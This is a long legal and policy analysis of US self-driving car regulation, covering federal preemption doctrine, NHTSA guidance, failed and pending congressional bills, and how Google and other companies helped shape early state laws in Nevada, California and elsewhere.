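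Under *Geier* and *Williamson*, whether federal law blocks a state suit over a choice the agency left open depends on why the agency left it open. A person injured by a robotaxi today can sue under state law because NHTSA has issued no standard on automated driving that the suit could obstruct. NHTSA might later let companies choose between two methods of detecting pedestrians. A suit arguing that a company should have used the other method would fail under *Geier* if NHTSA wanted a mix of methods on the road, but would probably reach a jury under *Williamson* if NHTSA only wanted to keep costs down.

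### NHTSA's advice to the states

NHTSA first advised states on self-driving cars in May 2013, after Nevada, Florida and California had passed laws on them. It recommended that states allow the cars on public roads only for testing, with a specially licensed person in the driver's seat who could take over, and that they require companies to report crashes. It also asked states not to write technical safety standards, and had none of its own, because the technology was at too early a stage.

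The 2016 federal policy included a model state policy, under which each state would name a lead agency and companies would apply to it before testing. Applicants would show that they could pay at least $5 million in damages. NHTSA also suggested that traffic law treat the automated system as the driver whenever it was driving, which would settle who had broken the law if a car ran a red light with nobody in the front seat. It asked companies for a safety assessment covering 15 topics and raised the idea of requiring federal approval before sale, which would have needed a new statute.

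The Trump administration replaced this policy in September 2017. It cut the topics to 12, made clear that companies did not have to submit anything, and dropped the model application. It also urged states not to turn the federal guidance into legal requirements, though they could still do so.

Federal officials have since become more explicit about wanting one set of rules. When NHTSA issued a framework for self-driving vehicles in April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it would bring the country closer to "a single national standard", according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. That September the agency announced plans to revise its standards on gear shifting, windshield wiping and lamps, which were written for vehicles with human drivers.

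On July 30, 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from federal standards that its vehicles do not meet, allowing it to build and deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year without steering wheels or pedals for two years. It was the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis. States still decide who may run a robotaxi service on their roads. On the same day, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards body to develop performance standards for automated driving.

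On September 3, the Department of Transportation released a national strategy that replaced its policy statements going back to 2016. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm analysis, stresses that the strategy is not binding and does not change the division between federal and state authority. According to the strategy, federal and state authority can also reinforce each other, since a traffic violation under state law may be evidence of a safety defect that NHTSA can investigate.

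It also describes a step that could displace state rules without action by Congress. NHTSA is preparing to ask for public comment on minimum standards for driving competence, and Morrison hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, says Congress would have to act before the industry partnership's standards could preempt state law. That is correct for voluntary standards, but if NHTSA adopted the same tests as a binding safety standard, the 1966 clause would apply at once, and a state's test of the same skill would have to be identical to the federal one.

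Removing a federal standard may leave states free to set their own. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless cars while keeping the requirements for stopping. A brake standard would still be in effect, so a state probably could not require a pedal. The agency also wants to drop the mirror requirement for these cars. If it did so and put nothing in its place, a state that wanted mirrors could argue, as the plaintiffs did in *Myrick*, that no federal standard covered the subject. A company opposing the state's rule would cite *Geier*, and the result would depend on how clearly NHTSA had explained that it wanted cars without mirrors.

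### The preemption clauses of 2017

The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388), which the House passed by voice vote on September 6, 2017, would have barred states and cities from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of self-driving cars unless their rule was identical to a federal standard. The 1966 clause is narrower because it applies only where a federal standard exists. Under the bill, states could not have regulated a subject at all if NHTSA had issued no standard for it.

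A second provision protected state laws on registration, licensing, driver training, insurance, law enforcement, crash investigations, inspections, congestion and traffic. It did not protect any such law that was an "unreasonable restriction" on the design, construction or performance of a self-driving car, and it did not define that phrase. The bill also stated that its preemption section should not be read to preempt common-law claims.

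In return, the bill would have required NHTSA to write a rule within two years making companies certify how they had addressed safety. NHTSA could not have delayed deployment while it reviewed the certifications. The bill would also have raised the number of vehicles that each manufacturer could exempt from existing safety standards, from 2,500 a year to 25,000 in the first year and eventually 100,000.

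The Senate's AV START Act (S. 1885), from Republican John Thune and Democrat Gary Peters, would have required companies to report to NHTSA on nine subjects, including cybersecurity, data recording and crashworthiness, and barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving cars on those subjects. The Commerce Committee cut the bill's exemption limits to 15,000 vehicles in the first year and 80,000 by the third, below those in the House bill. Both bills left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters union had wanted.

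### A robotaxi permit under the House bill

Suppose a state will issue a robotaxi permit only to companies that meet five conditions. One of them, a limit of 200 vehicles, comes from a bill before the District of Columbia Council, described in Rogers (2026), *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. The other four are typical of what states have asked for or considered.

| Condition | Under the 1966 clause | Under the 2017 House bill |
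|---|---|---|
| $5 million of insurance | Survives | Survives |
| A report on every crash within ten days | Survives | Survives |
| No more than 200 vehicles per company | Survives | Probably survives |
| A licensed person in every car | Survives | Probably preempted |
| A state test of whether the software stops for school buses | Survives | Preempted |

The 1966 clause does not preempt any of the conditions, because no federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. The House bill would not preempt the insurance requirement, since the bill protected insurance by name and the requirement does not affect how anyone builds a car. The state could also still require crash reports as part of crash investigation. But if it required each report to include video from a particular kind of recorder, it would be regulating the car's equipment, and the bill would preempt that part.

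The state could defend the limit of 200 vehicles as congestion management, since it restricts how many cars a company runs, not how they are designed. A company might reply that a limit on robotaxis but not on taxis is really aimed at the automated driving system, and the word "unreasonable" is vague enough that some judge could agree.

The state would argue that requiring a licensed person in the car is a licensing rule. But the requirement would prevent a car designed to drive with nobody inside from doing so, and a court would probably find that it unreasonably restricts the car's performance. The state would have a better argument if the requirement applied only during testing, when even the companies put people in the cars.

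The school-bus test plainly regulates performance, and NHTSA had no such test in 2017 for a state to copy, and still has none. The House bill would therefore have barred the state from requiring the test before issuing a permit. The state could still have enforced its traffic law against a robotaxi that passed a stopped school bus, as it would against any driver. Waymo's robotaxis later passed stopped school buses repeatedly.

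### How the Senate bill failed

The Senate bill's opponents objected mainly to the loss of tests like that one. In March 2018 five Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Thune and Peters that the bill would preempt state and local safety rules indefinitely, even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones. Four days later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Groups representing cities and state legislatures feared that the word "performance" was so broad that it could preempt their control of the streets. Both objections were about timing, because states would lose their power as soon as the bill became law, while NHTSA might take years to use its own.

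Safety groups also opposed the number of cars that could be exempted. A carmaker had to show that an exempt car was as safe as an ordinary one, but the groups doubted that NHTSA could check this for tens of thousands of cars when it had no accepted way to measure automated driving. Supporters answered that a company could not justify designing a car without a steering wheel if it could sell only 2,500 a year.

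The third dispute was over forced arbitration, in which customers give up the right to sue and must take their claims to a private arbitrator. The bills preserved common-law suits, but a passenger who accepted the terms of a ride-hailing app might have given up that right. States could not easily prevent this, because the Federal Arbitration Act preempts most state laws against such agreements. The trial lawyers' association and several Democrats therefore wanted Congress to ban these agreements for self-driving cars.

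Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, an opinion column in the *Washington Examiner*, blames the industry that profits from car accidents for the slow spread of self-driving cars. Trial lawyers did help to stall the 2017 legislation, but the dispute over arbitration was the easiest one to settle by adding a sentence to the bill. Settling it would not have satisfied the senators who objected to preemption itself.

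The Commerce Committee had approved the AV START Act by voice vote in October 2017. Thune hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop, but Feinstein and others refused. The slower route needed 60 votes to end debate and several days of floor time. In December 2018 Thune and Peters offered a revised text and tried to attach it to a year-end spending bill, but congressional leaders left it out. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2019, without a vote of the full Senate. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican who had worked on the House bill, introduced a new version in 2021, which also did not pass.

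### The bills of 2026

Three bills in 2026 dealt with separate parts of the subject, and each would treat state law differently.

| Bill | Effect on state law | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) | Would preempt state bans on deploying self-driving passenger cars, and possibly other state rules for them | Passed a House subcommittee 12–11 in February |
| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | Would let a federal agency override stricter state rules on driverless trucks | Passed a House committee 62–2 in May; no floor vote by November 6 |
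| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Would lead to federal standards for robotaxis at emergencies, which state standards might then have to match | Introduced in July |

Latta's new SELF DRIVE Act covers vehicles that can drive themselves at least some of the time, including those that need a human to take over on request. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. In *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley expects the bill to produce a federal safety standard very different from any before it.

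Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would preempt state laws on self-driving vehicles, while the Eno Center more specifically describes preemption of state and local rules that prohibit deployment. On that reading, the bill would preempt the licensed-person condition in the example above but not the insurance and crash-report requirements. But if NHTSA wrote the safety case into a federal standard, the 1966 clause could also preempt a state requirement for a different safety case.

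The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported an early draft of the bill because it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the bill would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation and would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already required. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had sponsored the bill with Latta but withdrew and voted against it in subcommittee on February 10. Every other Democrat on the subcommittee also voted no, though Dingell still predicted a bipartisan law. The bill was still before the full Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-August.

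The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year highway funding bill, would extend the Transportation Department's existing power over state truck safety rules to driverless trucks. Under existing law, the department can set aside a state rule stricter than its own if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulations or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. In 2018 it used this power against California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2021. Because the department would decide case by case, a state rule on driverless trucks would stand until the department set it aside.

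The office of Rep. Fong, the California Republican behind the trucking section, says the section mainly targets state laws requiring a human driver in trucks that can drive themselves. The section was part of a large bill that both parties wanted, which probably explains much of the 62–2 committee vote. The bill did not reach the House floor. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reports that dividing responsibility for highway bills among several Senate committees slowed the Senate's version. In September Congress extended the existing highway programs to December 11, 2026, instead of replacing them.

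In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written on November 6 for an advocacy group that opposes the bill, Davis (2026) thought the House was unlikely to vote on it before the session ended. Highway and vehicle bills were also missing from the priorities Politico listed on November 30, quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). Bills that do not pass expire with the session in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the transportation committee, wants to base the next highway bill on this one, so the trucking section could return.

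The third bill grew out of a July 2026 warning from NHTSA, which told developers there was "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would require companies to run an emergency hotline that answers within 30 seconds, and to keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of officials closing it off for an emergency. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews.

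San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported the bill, but it could limit California's own requirements for dealing with emergency crews, which the state updated in April 2026. If NHTSA issued the federal minimum as an ordinary vehicle safety standard, the 1966 clause would stop California from requiring more on the same aspect of performance, unless the text of the bill protected stricter state rules.

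### What the failed bills show

The texts of these bills are good evidence of what their sponsors wanted and of how far the 1966 clause fell short of it, but weaker evidence of what Congress as a whole wanted. The House passed the 2017 bill by voice vote, without recording how each member voted. The Senate never voted on its own version, so nobody knows whether 60 senators would have supported it. No court has interpreted the bills' wording, so the phrase "unreasonable restriction" might have preserved most state permits or very few, and the results in the example above are predictions.

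Committee votes show that agreement became harder to reach. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the 2017 House bill 54–0, while its successor passed a subcommittee by one vote. By then robotaxis were carrying paying passengers, unions were campaigning over drivers' jobs, and more states had rules to defend. These changes may have reduced support, as may differences between the bills' terms, but the vote counts alone don't show how much each mattered.

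Companies had also found ways to grow without a new federal law, so their business did not depend on winning over the last few senators. Waymo converted ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels, so it did not need the higher exemption limits, and it could start in states that allowed driverless service. Zoox needed an exemption, which NHTSA eventually granted under existing law. Preemption would still have helped both companies enter places such as Washington, D.C., which does not allow cars to operate without a driver.

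Duffy asked Congress in July 2026 for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority" over state laws, which suggests the department does not believe it can override state permits on its own. Congress had not granted the request by early December. The competence standards NHTSA is preparing would give the department part of that authority through the 1966 clause, but only over the driving skills they measure. States would keep control of permits, insurance and traffic law.

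## Records of who drafted the first rules

The state permit rules that Congress tried to displace in 2017 began with two laws that Google sought, in Nevada in 2011 and California in 2012. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Pritchard, 2014), an Associated Press investigation, describes the campaign as unusual because the company asked for regulation. Committee minutes, successive drafts and interviews document much of what happened.

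Such records can establish that a company supplied expertise, that it got text it wanted, or that the text harmed the public or the company's rivals. Attendance at meetings and officials' recollections are usually enough to prove that a company gave advice. Proving that it got the text it wanted, and so that the rule is industry-shaped, requires matching a request to a change in the wording. Whether the text did harm depends on the rule's later effects, whoever wrote it. Gosselin (2015) points out in a law journal note, *Navigating the Policy Landscape to Bring Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Your State*, that one policy can serve both an interest group and the general public. Under the definition Gosselin uses, a policy is in the general interest if citizens would support it if they knew as much as the officials who adopted it.

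### Nevada's Assembly Bill 511

By early 2011 Google's test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. Pritchard's claim that driverless cars were "almost certainly illegal" at the time is doubtful. Bryant Walker Smith, then a legal scholar at Stanford, later argued in an article that they were probably legal, and California's own legislative analysts found nothing in state law requiring a human driver. Google's stronger motive was fear that legislators would first take up the subject after a bad accident.

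In January 2011 David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, met Anthony Levandowski, a leader of Google's self-driving car project, at a trade show in Las Vegas. Goldwater suggested starting in Nevada, where the legislature tends to regulate lightly, before trying California, and Google hired him.

By February 22, Goldwater was speaking to the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation, which was considering a ban on using phones at the wheel. He gave the senators a handout with wording for two amendments that would exempt self-driving cars, according to the committee's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011). He also told them that Google was working with the Assembly's transportation committee on a bill to create a driver's license for "robotic cars", and that the governor's office and the head of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) supported the technology.

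The Nevada Assembly Committee on Transportation heard that bill, AB 511, on April 7, and its *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) are the best evidence of how members saw Google's part in it. When Assemblyman Jason Frierson asked why the bill had the Department of Transportation, not the DMV, set insurance requirements, Goldwater, Google's lobbyist, said he thought it was "a drafting issue" and that he would accept a change. Frierson then asked him what the bill meant by having the DMV "provide for" testing, and Goldwater explained "the vision for the bill".

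The DMV changed the text. Its deputy director proposed replacing the new class of license with an endorsement on an ordinary one, which removed the cost to the state. Nobody testified against the bill.

Pritchard reports that the bill passed too quickly for potential opponents, mainly carmakers, to influence it. But the minutes show that AB 511 combined two unrelated requests, and that a General Motors lobbyist presented the other one, on parking for electric cars, just before Goldwater spoke. So at least one large carmaker knew about the bill and let it pass. General Motors may have cared more about parking, or thought self-driving cars were too far off to matter.

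People outside the capitol knew less about the bill's origins. In an April commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011), the writer guessed that newspaper coverage of Google's cars had prompted the bill. The writer also called the bill's definition of a self-driving car circular and worried that it could cover a Lexus that parked itself. In May the *New York Times* reported that Google was "quietly lobbying" for the legislation, in an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Google Lobbies Nevada To Allow Driverless Cars*.

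Pritchard also partly credits the test rides for the governor's enthusiasm. *Nevada creates rules for self-driving vehicles* (Whaley, 2012) dates a ride by Governor Brian Sandoval to July 2011, five months after Goldwater told senators that the governor's office was on his side, so that ride cannot have won the office over.

### The DMV's drafting sessions

The finished statute contained little detail on how the cars should operate. As reproduced in Justia's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013), it required the DMV to adopt regulations on insurance, minimum safety standards and testing, and to confine testing to specified areas. The department had to write the remaining rules within months.

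Bruce Breslow, the department's director, had been fascinated by driverless cars since seeing an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair. He shelved other projects and moved money around to avoid asking for the $200,000 the work required. His staff knew nothing about the technology and at first panicked. Google sent David Estrada, the legal director of its Google X division, from San Francisco to meetings in Carson City. The department later admitted that it "does not have the expertise" to write technical testing standards, so it clearly relied on outside expertise.

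Breslow also credited Estrada with suggestions that made the rules far shorter and less onerous. He had feared they would end up like the "Manhattan telephone book" as everyone contributed, he said in Government Technology's *Google's Autonomous Cars*. Smith attended a session at which Google, not the DMV, answered suggestions from the car industry. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he told Pritchard.

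This is good evidence that Google influenced the text, since Breslow had no obvious reason to give a company credit for his own department's work. But he did not list the clauses that Estrada removed or softened. A partial check is possible by comparing two published versions, the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), from October, and its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), which took effect the following March.

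| Subject | October 2011 draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bond a company must post to test | $1 million | $1 million for up to five cars, $2 million for six to ten, $3 million for more |
| People in a test car | Two, both in the front seats | Two, unless the DMV approves otherwise |
| Crashes during testing | No duty to report in the testing sections | Report within ten business days |
| Data from the 30 seconds before a crash | Car must store it | Car must store it on a separate read-only device; data kept for three years |
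| Legal driver when nobody is inside | The automated system takes on the driver's duties | The person who started the system |

Most of these changes made the rules stricter, so if Google shortened the rules, it probably did so before October or by keeping out other people's proposals. The last change in the table would suit a company that builds driving software, because it makes the customer responsible for obeying traffic law. The DMV did not attribute that change to anyone, and police officers might have wanted it too, since they need a person to ticket.

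Both versions required a company to have driven 10,000 miles in self-driving mode before it could test in Nevada. Google had passed that figure many times over, while a newcomer would have to drive the miles in another state or on a private track. If any provision harmed Google's rivals, it was most likely this one, but it had an obvious safety purpose and did not keep competitors out for long. Google received the first license in May 2012, and four more companies followed, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry*.

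The adopted rules came with an official account of the public comments. Fifteen people attended the workshop in December 2011 and twelve attended the final hearing in February. Written comments came from Google, two associations of carmakers, the parts maker Denso, insurers and one private citizen from Caltech. No consumer or road-safety group appears on the list.

Carmakers asked for an exemption, arguing that their vehicles already met federal safety standards. The DMV refused because no federal standard covered self-driving. Carmakers also wanted protection from lawsuits over technology that someone else had installed in their cars, and the DMV replied that this was a matter for the courts. Insurers, who along with the police had asked for the crash-data recorder, had more success. After the final hearing, the DMV extended the storage period from two years to three, using language from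 the insurance and car industries. It also added that carmakers did not have to alter recorders that federal rules already covered.

The insurers' success is the best documented in Nevada, because both their request and the resulting clause are in writing. Google's success was probably larger, but the evidence for it is what Breslow and Smith remembered.

### California's SB 1298

Google met State Senator Alex Padilla, an engineering graduate of MIT, in January 2012, and he agreed to sponsor a bill. Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, who did not want a flagship company to move jobs out of the state. In March he arrived at the press conference in the driver's seat of a Google car. The bill file does not show this history. California Legislature (2012) listed the source of SB 1298 as "Author", meaning Padilla, and named Google among the supporters.

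The most contested question was whether a car could drive with nobody inside. Cornwell (2012) wrote in *Bill Analysis*, prepared for a senate committee, that the bill's April version explicitly allowed this under certain conditions. By May the bill required a licensed person in the driver's seat until a vehicle met federal requirements for operating without one. The June version let either federal or California rules lift that requirement, which would end on January 1, 2017 in any case.

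Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012), thought this was premature. He expected a future legislature to authorize cars without drivers once testing had reassured the public, but wrote that "that assurance has not been achieved." He suggested three amendments, and the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2012) of August 24, on the nearly final text, shows what became of them.

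| Posner's suggestion in June | The bill in late August |
|---|---|
| Tell buyers what data the car collects, instead of limiting collection | Adopted |
| Remove the provisions that could allow cars with nobody inside | Not adopted, but the DMV must hold public hearings, may require a driver, and may not let an approval take effect within 180 days of the application |
| Have an independent body approved by the DMV set the tests and judge the results | Not adopted, but the DMV may set testing standards and must be satisfied that the cars are safe |

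Posner told Pritchard that Padilla did not want to give up driverless cars, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that." Posner was drawing an inference about a conversation he was not part of. The documents show only that Google backed the bill, that its sponsor kept the provision the committee's analyst wanted to remove, and that the safeguards around that provision grew over the summer. Posner had wanted a later legislature to vote on the matter, but the final bill left the decision to a department, which only had to notify the legislature.

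That choice did not work out as Google had hoped. The DMV's December 2015 draft rules for public use left cars without drivers to later regulations. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, complained that the draft "maintains the same old status quo", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Regulation of Self-Driving Cars Headed for the Fast Lane*. California did not allow testing with nobody inside until April 2018. The text that gave Google a legal route to driverless operation also gave the DMV the power to delay it for years.

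Carmakers fought over a different part of the bill, its liability language. Google was then adding its equipment to Toyotas and Lexuses, and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers feared that people injured when the equipment failed would sue the maker of the original car. The Alliance and another trade group, Global Automakers, opposed the bill in June. IT World Canada reported that the dispute delayed the committee's vote, and that members then approved the bill 11–0 on condition that work on the liability language continue. The parties still had not agreed by August, and the bill went forward without protecting carmakers from such suits.

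Pritchard attributes the carmakers' defeat to trial lawyers, who lobbied to keep carmakers liable, rather than to Google. The legislature's analyst noted that courts could already interpret existing law as protecting the carmakers, who wanted explicit wording. Losing exposed them to some added legal risk but did not keep them out of the market. Five years later, Nevada adopted a related protection that gave makers of self-driving systems immunity for damage caused by other people's unauthorized modifications, according to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

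Privacy advocates lost more clearly. They asked that cars collect only the data needed for driving unless the owner agreed to more, but they got a disclosure requirement instead. Google may well have preferred that outcome, but the idea of requiring disclosure appears in Posner's analysis with his own reason for it, that nobody could easily define which data a car needs.

The Senate approved the final text 33–0, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on September 25 at Google's headquarters.

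### Michigan, Virginia and Arizona

Michigan's law of December 2016 is the clearest case of a text that favored some companies over others. It let companies run driverless ride fleets, which it called SAVE projects, but only if they were "motor vehicle manufacturers". Established carmakers met that definition automatically. A technology company could also qualify, but among other conditions, it had to have logged a million miles of self-driving on public roads with a test driver, a hundred times what Nevada had required. Google's project had passed two million miles that October. Uber, which had begun carrying passengers in self-driving cars only in September, was far short of a million.

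General Motors supported the law, and in 2017 it promoted similar bills in other states over the opposition of Waymo, Uber and Lyft. The limit had a public reason, since established carmakers already certify their vehicles to federal standards and carry out recalls. But a legislature worried about safety could have applied those duties to any company that ran a fleet. It is clear who would benefit from the limit without an insider's account, unlike in Nevada.

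Virginia's 2017 law on sidewalk delivery robots allowed robots weighing up to 50 pounds, not counting cargo, to travel at no more than 10 miles an hour. The technology news site Recode reported at the time that the bill's two sponsors had worked on it with Starship Technologies, an Estonian company whose robots were light enough to qualify. Competitors were building heavier ones. A low weight limit also protects pedestrians, so it is hard to tell whether the limit was meant to improve safety or to favor Starship. Idaho set its limit at 80 pounds the same year, so legislators could regard a higher limit as safe.

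Starship did not get everything a delivery company might want. Virginia let its cities and counties set stricter rules or keep the robots out.

Arizona acted by executive order, so companies had no bill to fight over. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars, and he set up an oversight committee. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in San Francisco because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, and Ducey welcomed them in a public statement that mocked California's regulations.

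In March 2018, days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the *Guardian* published emails showing that Uber had offered Ducey's staff workspace in San Francisco and that Ducey had promoted one of its services on Twitter at the company's request. The newspaper also reported that Uber had begun testing in Arizona in August 2016 with the knowledge of the governor's office but without telling the public. The governor's office denied that any testing had been secret.

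The emails are strong evidence that Uber had access and favorable treatment, but weaker evidence that it shaped the 2015 order, which was open to every company and which its competitors also used. Arizona did the public more serious harm by having no equivalent of California's required crash reports and permits, which left residents with little way of knowing how the tests were going. Ducey suspended Uber's testing within days of the death, which he could do by letter because no statute prevented it.

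### Support for laws that bar city rules

Companies that disagreed about fleets or liability often agreed on limiting local rules. In 2015 Tennessee stopped its local governments from banning cars just because they drive themselves. Nevada's 2017 law went further and barred local governments from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on self-driving vehicles. Virginia and Michigan adopted similar limits on local drone rules in 2016.

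Car fleet operators and drone makers support these laws, as they support federal preemption, to avoid a patchwork of rules. Gosselin's summary of interest-group theory suggests why they often succeed. Groups do best when they care intensely about an issue and can organize easily. A few companies can afford to lobby one legislature, while the residents who might object are spread over hundreds of towns and each have little at stake.

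This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a company wrote any particular clause. Legislators have their own reasons to keep power at the state level, and a state courting an industry may not need prompting. The laws' wording also matters. Tennessee's cities could still apply to robotaxis any rule that they applied to all cars, while Nevada's wording leaves cities much less room and so limits residents' influence over their own streets more.

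### The officials' reply

Padilla conceded that Google's high profile helped his bill but said his office made the decisions: "We're always going to have the final say." Nevada's DMV similarly described Google at the time as one of several partners, along with carmakers, insurers, universities and the police.

The reply is correct about authority. Legislators voted on both bills, and both departments could refuse companies' requests, as Nevada's did with the carmakers and California's later did with Google. The reply is less convincing as a denial of influence, because officials who depend on one company to explain a technology may choose freely among options that the company has described. In Nevada's official account, the requests that the DMV turned down came from carmakers and insurers. Google had probably made its own requests earlier, in the drafting sessions.

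Participants also have reasons to exaggerate. Goldwater told the *Las Vegas Sun* that the 2011 law had a "tremendous economic impact", while Smith told the same newspaper it was unclear whether such a law had increased testing anywhere. A Transport Topics profile, *Lawyer David Estrada Takes On Autonomous Safety Questions at Nuro*, credits Estrada with drafting the first legislation in states including California, Florida and Nevada. But in Nevada, Goldwater presented the bill to the Assembly committee, and according to Pritchard, Estrada was involved later, when the DMV was writing its rules. Stanford's oral history of the Nevada law, which Smith introduces in *How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law*, had a panel of three state officials and Estrada, but no carmaker.

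These cases are not a fair sample. Reporters investigated Google and Uber because the companies were famous, and the Uber emails attracted attention because someone had died. A trade association that supplies a paragraph to a friendly legislator rarely makes the news. Failed attempts are even less visible. Gosselin counted 18 states that considered laws favorable to self-driving cars in a single legislative session and either rejected them or took no action. Nobody has studied those states as Pritchard studied Nevada and California, so it is not known how often a company that asked for a law got one.

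## Comparisons of state laws on self-driving cars

Google helped shape the first laws on self-driving cars in Nevada and California, but a legislature can replace an industry-shaped rule unless something makes change difficult. If the early rules became locked in, the later record should show that other states copied the first text, that the text survived after the technology and the industry had changed, that people who wanted a different rule tried and failed to get one, and that federal law adopted the state rule.

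Spread and survival are weaker evidence of lock-in than the other checks, since a text can spread because it is good and survive because nobody minds it. Most state laws survive anyway. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) studied 602 state policies with a database that does not record repeals, because repeals are rare. Failed attempts to change a law come closest to the definition of lock-in, since they show that somebody preferred another rule. Federal adoption would make a rule hardest to undo, because one state could no longer abandon it.

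### Studies of how the laws spread

*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) sorted state laws on self-driving cars from 2010 to 2023 into six components, using a database from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Five components concerned business: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, requirements for operators, and testing. The sixth was the privacy of the data that cars collect. Eighteen states had authorized testing on public roads, and five had addressed privacy. The Northeast was generally cautious, while Southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive.

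Mallinson and colleagues sort some laws loosely. Under commercial policy, for example, they include an Indiana change to fuel taxes and a Connecticut law that lets an official enter private land to restore rail service. Their count of five states with privacy rules (California, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania) is also doubtful. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review for the District of Columbia's transportation department, reprints a table of state laws from about June 2023 that marks nine states for privacy, and only California is on both lists. The lists differ partly because Mallinson and colleagues counted laws in Michigan and Nevada that do not specifically mention self-driving cars. In both counts, most states had no such rule.

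Sorting state laws by their components, even perfectly, would show which states have similar laws but not why. One state may have copied another, both may have responded to the same problem, or the same company may have lobbied both.

*Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (Bridgelall and Tolliver, 2024) examines which characteristics of the 48 contiguous states are associated with rules that make a human backup driver optional. Bridgelall and Tolliver began with 55 characteristics, removed 28 totals that mainly reflected a state's size and eight measures that closely tracked others, and trained ten kinds of machine-learning model on the remaining 19. In the best-performing model, states where the backup driver was optional tended to have fewer people per square mile, less port traffic, more road deaths per person and more residents per transit agency. Bridgelall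 and Tolliver suggest that states with dangerous roads or strained transit may see self-driving cars as a remedy.

The evidence for that idea is thin. All ten models predicted poorly, and the paper warns against reading the correlations as causes. The figures for every characteristic date from 2021, years after several of the laws had passed. The models also don't include which state acted first, so they could not have detected copying.

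Bridgelall and Tolliver found no statistically significant link between a state's party leaning and its rule on human drivers. Yet one of the most important characteristics in their model was the number of Democratic electoral votes per million residents, which is zero in nearly every state that voted Republican in 2020. With only 48 states, a party effect could easily exist without reaching significance. DellaVigna and Kim found a strong party effect on state policies in general. Until 2000, states were most likely to adopt their neighbors' policies, but since then party control has been the best predictor of what a state adopts.

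A follow-up study, *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), addresses copying more directly. It combines interviews with a statistical analysis of pairs of states, which can show what kinds of states follow others. It reports substantial evidence that states learned from one another, helped by intergovernmental organizations and private companies. Interviews can reveal where an official first saw an idea, which a table of statutes cannot. But learning with a company's help is hard to tell apart from lobbying, because a lobbyist who shows legislators another state's statute is informing them and also choosing which statute they see.

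These three studies of self-driving laws do not cover drone laws, which spread faster. At least 44 states passed drone laws in the ten years after 2013, while 12 years after Nevada's self-driving law, the table in the District's review lists 35 states and the District itself. These counts do not show whether legislators copied one another's drone laws either.

### Nevada's changes to its own law

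Nevada's 2011 statute defined a self-driving car as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a human's active intervention (quoted in Blackman 2012, *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law*). The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles narrowed this definition almost immediately in *Adopted Regulation R084-11*, which excluded cars that had only driver aids such as parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

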